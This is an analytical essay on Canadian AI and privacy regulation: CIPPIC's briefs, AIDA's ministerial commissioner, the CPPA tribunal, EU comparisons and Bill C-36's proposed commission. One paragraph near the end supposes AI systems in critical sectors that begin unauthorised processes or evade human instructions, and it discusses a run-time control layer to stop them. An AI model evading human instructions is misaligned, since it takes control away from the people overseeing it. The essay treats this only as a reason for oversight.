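In its 2026 brief, CIPPIC recommends a "risk classification matrix of harms" like the EU's, but based on Canadian legal traditions and the public interest, with duties that remain proportionate for open-source developers. This is better than relying on a single phrase about the rights of Canadians, as CIPPIC did before, because different levels of risk can bring different duties and Parliament would not have to divide all systems into just two groups.

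CIPPIC's summary does not specify the levels, which harms would count or who would assign a system to a level. It also does not explain what basing the matrix on Canadian law would change. The matrix could use the prohibited grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, as AIDA already did in its definition of biased output. That would help identify bias in the screening software, but it would not determine how much risk puts the software at a higher level.

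The clinic also advises Canada to align with the EU AI Act. It announced the brief five weeks before the EU adopted the postponement. A Canadian law that closely followed the European one could list recruitment software as high-risk immediately, but Parliament would have to decide whether to make companies comply before their European competitors have to.

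## Who would enforce the AI and privacy rules

CIPPIC's third objection, according to Liauw and Krishnamurthy, was that the minister whose department promotes Canadian industry would also have enforced AIDA against that industry.

### A commissioner inside the department

Section 32 of AIDA would have given the minister general powers, such as issuing guidelines on how to comply. Section 33 would have let the minister designate a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner and choose which powers to delegate, but it did not require the minister to designate anyone. It also set no term of office, so a minister who disliked a commissioner's decisions could have chosen another official.

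Suppose the commissioner wants to audit a large AI company while the minister is trying to persuade it to open a laboratory in Montreal. The commissioner could order the audit if the minister had delegated that power, but would know that the minister wanted the laboratory and could take the power back.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy found this conflict in ISED's mandate, which includes improving conditions for investment, raising Canada's innovation performance and increasing its share of global trade. The mandate also includes building a fair and competitive marketplace, which good enforcement would help. CIPPIC claims only a potential for conflict and cites no case in which ISED treated a company leniently to protect investment. A potential conflict is enough for an argument about how to design a regulator, since Parliament has to choose the design before anyone knows how the minister will behave.

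CIPPIC also relies on *The Governance of Regulators*, 2014 guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Liauw and Krishnamurthy cite it to argue that a regulator should be structurally separate and at "arm's length" from government, should not have conflicting functions, and needs independence even more when the government is itself a stakeholder.

The guidance is more conditional than this summary suggests. It recommends considering an independent regulator in some situations, such as when the public needs to see that decisions are impartial or when the same rules bind both government and private bodies. It also accepts giving a regulator conflicting functions if combining them has a clear public benefit and the regulator can manage the risks. AIDA fit the first situation well. It would also have fit the second if Parliament had accepted CIPPIC's recommendation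 to include the public sector, which the bill excluded. A minister of industry could hardly have audited the RCMP while serving in the same cabinet as the minister responsible for it. CIPPIC's first and third recommendations therefore depend on each other more than the report acknowledges.

The paper's argument from other commissioners is weaker. Liauw and Krishnamurthy argue that the AI commissioner should be independent because many federal commissioners are, citing the Privacy Commissioner and the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner. Both of these officials investigate people in government, so they cannot work for a minister. An official who investigates only private companies might need less protection.

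### The case for ministerial enforcement

The Government of Canada argued in its companion document that writing the commissioner's role into the Act would separate it from ISED's other work and let the commissioner build a centre of expertise. The government planned to spend the first years on education, guidelines and helping companies comply voluntarily. The minister would not have been responsible for prosecuting offences.

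There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. When nobody has enforced an AI law before, it helps if the people who write the regulations hear quickly from the people who apply them. A minister also has to answer questions in the House of Commons, while an independent regulator that makes bad decisions can be hard to correct. Canada already trusts departments to regulate dangerous products. Health Canada, which reports to the Minister of Health, decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell.

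The Health Canada comparison is of limited help to ISED because Health Canada's main job is to protect health, not to increase drug exports. The Competition Bureau is a closer comparison. It is part of ISED for administrative purposes, but cabinet appoints the Commissioner of Competition, whose investigative powers come directly from the Competition Act. Parliament could have given the AI commissioner a similar position without creating a new agency. This would have addressed much but not all of CIPPIC's concern, because cabinet would still have chosen the commissioner.

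The minister's 2023 amendments aimed to strengthen and clarify the commissioner's role, partly so that the commissioner could cooperate with other regulators. Stronger powers would have made the commissioner more useful but not independent of the minister, and CIPPIC's January 2024 brief still asked for full independence. Yuka Sai, a lawyer with the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, had also told the committee that AIDA did not provide for independent oversight, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

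### How independent the European authorities had to be

Liauw and Krishnamurthy urged Canada to "follow the European model" and create an independent or external regulator, though the European draft did not clearly require one. The draft proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the European Commission and the member states, but only to give advice. National authorities, which each member state would have to establish or designate, would do most of the enforcement.

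Article 59 of the draft required member states to organise these authorities so as to safeguard their "objectivity and impartiality", but not to make them independent of government. A member state could probably have chosen a unit within its economy ministry, as long as the unit made impartial decisions. Canada was proposing something similar, although AIDA had no equivalent impartiality requirement.

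The adopted EU AI Act is stricter. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This still governs how they make decisions more than their place in government. Spain's AI supervisory agency, for example, operates under the ministry responsible for digital policy. The Act sets a higher standard for high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, where the government itself uses the AI. Member states must assign oversight of these systems to their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

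The EU has a conflict similar to ISED's. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and it also runs programmes to help the European AI industry grow. CIPPIC could not have known this in 2023, because the draft had no such rules. But anyone who now recommends the European model has to explain why the Commission's conflict is acceptable if ISED's is not.

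European privacy law would have been a better benchmark for this objection. Geist (2026) explains in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* that the General Data Protection Regulation requires every EU member state to have an independent data protection authority, and that this requirement comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### The Privacy Commissioner and the proposed tribunal

Liauw and Krishnamurthy wrote that the Privacy Commissioner could provide "truly independent oversight" of the CPPA because the commissioner reports directly to Parliament. They were right about the independence, but they did not discuss the limits of the commissioner's powers. Under the CPPA, the commissioner would have investigated complaints and could have ordered a company to change its practices, but only the bill's new privacy tribunal could have imposed a financial penalty.

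The tribunal would also have heard appeals from the commissioner's findings and orders. A company that lost at the tribunal could have asked the Federal Court to review the decision, then gone to the Federal Court of Appeal and, with permission, to the Supreme Court of Canada.

In its submission to INDU, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) objected that the tribunal added a level of review, which meant more delay and cost for everyone. It noted that provinces with similar privacy laws had no such tribunal and sent these cases directly to court. The Office would have accepted the tribunal if its decisions had gone straight to the Federal Court of Appeal. Alternatively, it suggested letting the commissioner impose penalties and having the Federal Court review them.

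The Office found other weaknesses in the commissioner's powers:

- A company that used personal information for an inappropriate purpose would not have faced an administrative penalty for it, although the Office considered the rule against this a cornerstone of the law.
- The commissioner could have settled a case through a compliance agreement only during an investigation. Once the case reached the next stage, a formal inquiry, the commissioner would have had to continue even if both sides wanted to settle.
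- If a company broke such an agreement, the commissioner would have had to hold an inquiry and issue an order before going to court. Under PIPEDA, the commissioner can go to court immediately.

Sai was harsher and told INDU that the tribunal was "purpose-built to kill enforcement". She expected industry to capture it, compared it with the Competition Tribunal and warned that it would delay class actions until they were no longer worth bringing. The CPPA would have let people sue only after the commissioner or the tribunal had found a violation and the time for appeals had passed, so each appeal would have delayed their lawsuits.

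The tribunal had a legitimate purpose, and there is little evidence that anyone designed it to block enforcement. Many people think that whoever investigates a company should not also set its penalty, especially when the penalty could be millions of dollars. But a court can provide that check without a new tribunal. Sai's preferred design matched the Office's alternative, in which the commissioner issues penalties and the Federal Court hears appeals.

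These objections came from the Office and the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, not from CIPPIC. *Planned Obsolescence* takes no position on the tribunal, and in its children's privacy paper the clinic asked only for new duties on companies. The omission matters because the Privacy Commissioner, though independent, could not impose a penalty under Bill C-27. The minister could have been given effective powers over AI but was not independent. Copying the CPPA's model into AIDA would have fixed only the lack of independence.

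### Bill C-36 and the new commission

The government has since dropped the tribunal, but it now proposes to take responsibility for private-sector privacy away from the Privacy Commissioner. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada would enforce Bill C-36, the privacy bill that Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced on June 15, 2026.

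Cabinet would appoint the commission's five members and designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, according to Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Under Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the commissioner would investigate complaints and issue notices of contravention, which could include penalties and orders. The wider commission could review those notices, and a company could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court.

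This process is close to the simpler one that the Privacy Commissioner's office wanted in 2023, but it would add an internal review and give the powers to someone else. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the Government of Canada's (2026) summary of the bill. Fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5%.

The new commission would also enforce online safety rules under Bill C-34, which would ban social media accounts for children under 16. The government argues that a single body could handle problems that involve both privacy and safety, such as age checks and synthetic content. Geist considers the change a serious loss of independence, because a cabinet appointee would replace an official whom both houses of Parliament confirm. He knows of no comparable democracy that puts its online harms regulator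 in charge of private-sector privacy. The United Kingdom and Australia each have separate regulators for privacy and online safety, which coordinate on age checks.

Geist's other objection seems at least as important. Privacy law covers banks, airlines, insurers and shops, and most of what they do with personal information has nothing to do with social media. A commission that has to police the largest platforms may not have much time for a complaint about an insurer. Under the OECD's test, the government has identified a benefit from combining the two jobs, but it would still need to show that the commission would not neglect one for the other.

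The new commission's independence falls between that of the two regulators CIPPIC compared in 2023. It would not be part of the minister's department, as the AI and Data Commissioner would have been, but cabinet would choose its members. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne welcomed the stronger enforcement powers and only noted that they would go to another body. He promised Parliament his full views later.

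The bill does not revive AIDA. Its main rule on AI, as described in WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law*, is that a company must explain any automated prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A rejected job applicant might get an explanation from an employer covered by the Act, but the bill would not require the developer of the hiring software to test it for bias, which AIDA might have required.

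Bill C-36 had completed only first reading by late August 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026) and was still waiting for the fall session on September 19 (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Its regulator depends on Bill C-34, which a Commons committee planned to start studying in the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Geist expects no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later, even if both bills pass, because Bill C-36 requires so many steps before it takes effect.

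### Independent oversight without a single regulator

In its 2026 brief, CIPPIC still wants independent oversight, with transparent audits and a way for people to complain. But it now says that Canada should not have a single AI regulator, just as it has none for the internet. Government departments and existing regulators would each develop the expertise to deal with AI in their own areas. CIPPIC cites the Office of the Privacy Commissioner as an example and asks the government to support the Office's work on AI.

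This refines CIPPIC's position on independence but reverses its position on structure. In 2023, CIPPIC asked for one independent regulator rather than several. Its comparison with the internet suggests that it now does not want a central regulator at all, though the two positions would be compatible if it meant only that an AI regulator should not work alone.

The new position has the advantage that a health regulator knows more than a general AI regulator would about how a diagnostic tool can hurt a patient. It also fits the EU AI Act better than the 2023 position did, because EU countries can divide enforcement among several authorities, including those that already supervise medical devices and banks.

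CIPPIC's summary includes "government departments" among the bodies that would oversee AI. If ISED became responsible for AI in the industries it promotes, the conflict CIPPIC identified in 2023 would return. The brief could avoid this by calling for every body that enforces AI rules to be independent of the minister responsible for the industry, but the summary does not mention such a condition.

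The other risk is that nobody would be responsible for some systems. The Ottawa company that sells résumé-screening software is not a bank, a broadcaster or a maker of medical devices, so the regulators of those industries would not oversee it. A privacy regulator could examine how it uses applicants' data, and a human rights commission could hear a complaint of discrimination, but neither would necessarily check the software before an employer used it. Most of the employers would also be under provincial law. The comparison with the internet is not very reassuring either, because about a week after CIPPIC announced its brief, the government introduced Bill C-34, which proposed a new regulator for online harms.

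Regulators also need to be able to work together. When the Privacy Commissioner's office investigated the dating website Ashley Madison, it could share information with the United States Federal Trade Commission but not with Canada's Competition Bureau. The CPPA would have allowed some cooperation with the Bureau but did not list the AI and Data Commissioner as a partner, so the Privacy Commissioner's office asked Parliament to add that commissioner. Under CIPPIC's new model, similar gaps could appear between many more pairs of regulators.

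CIPPIC also wants a "run-time layer of control" for AI in critical sectors such as energy, telecommunications and health care. The layer would monitor a system while it operates and stop it if it began an unauthorised process or evaded human instructions. Sector regulators are well placed to judge when a shutdown is safe, since switching off an AI that balances a power grid could cause a blackout. But many of them would need the same technical specialists, so a shared expert body would probably be useful even if each regulator kept its own enforcement powers.

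Twelve days after CIPPIC asked for more support for the Privacy Commissioner's work on AI, the government proposed in Bill C-36 to limit that office to the public sector. The commissioner could still examine how federal departments use personal information in AI systems, but a complaint about a private company's chatbot would go to the new commission.
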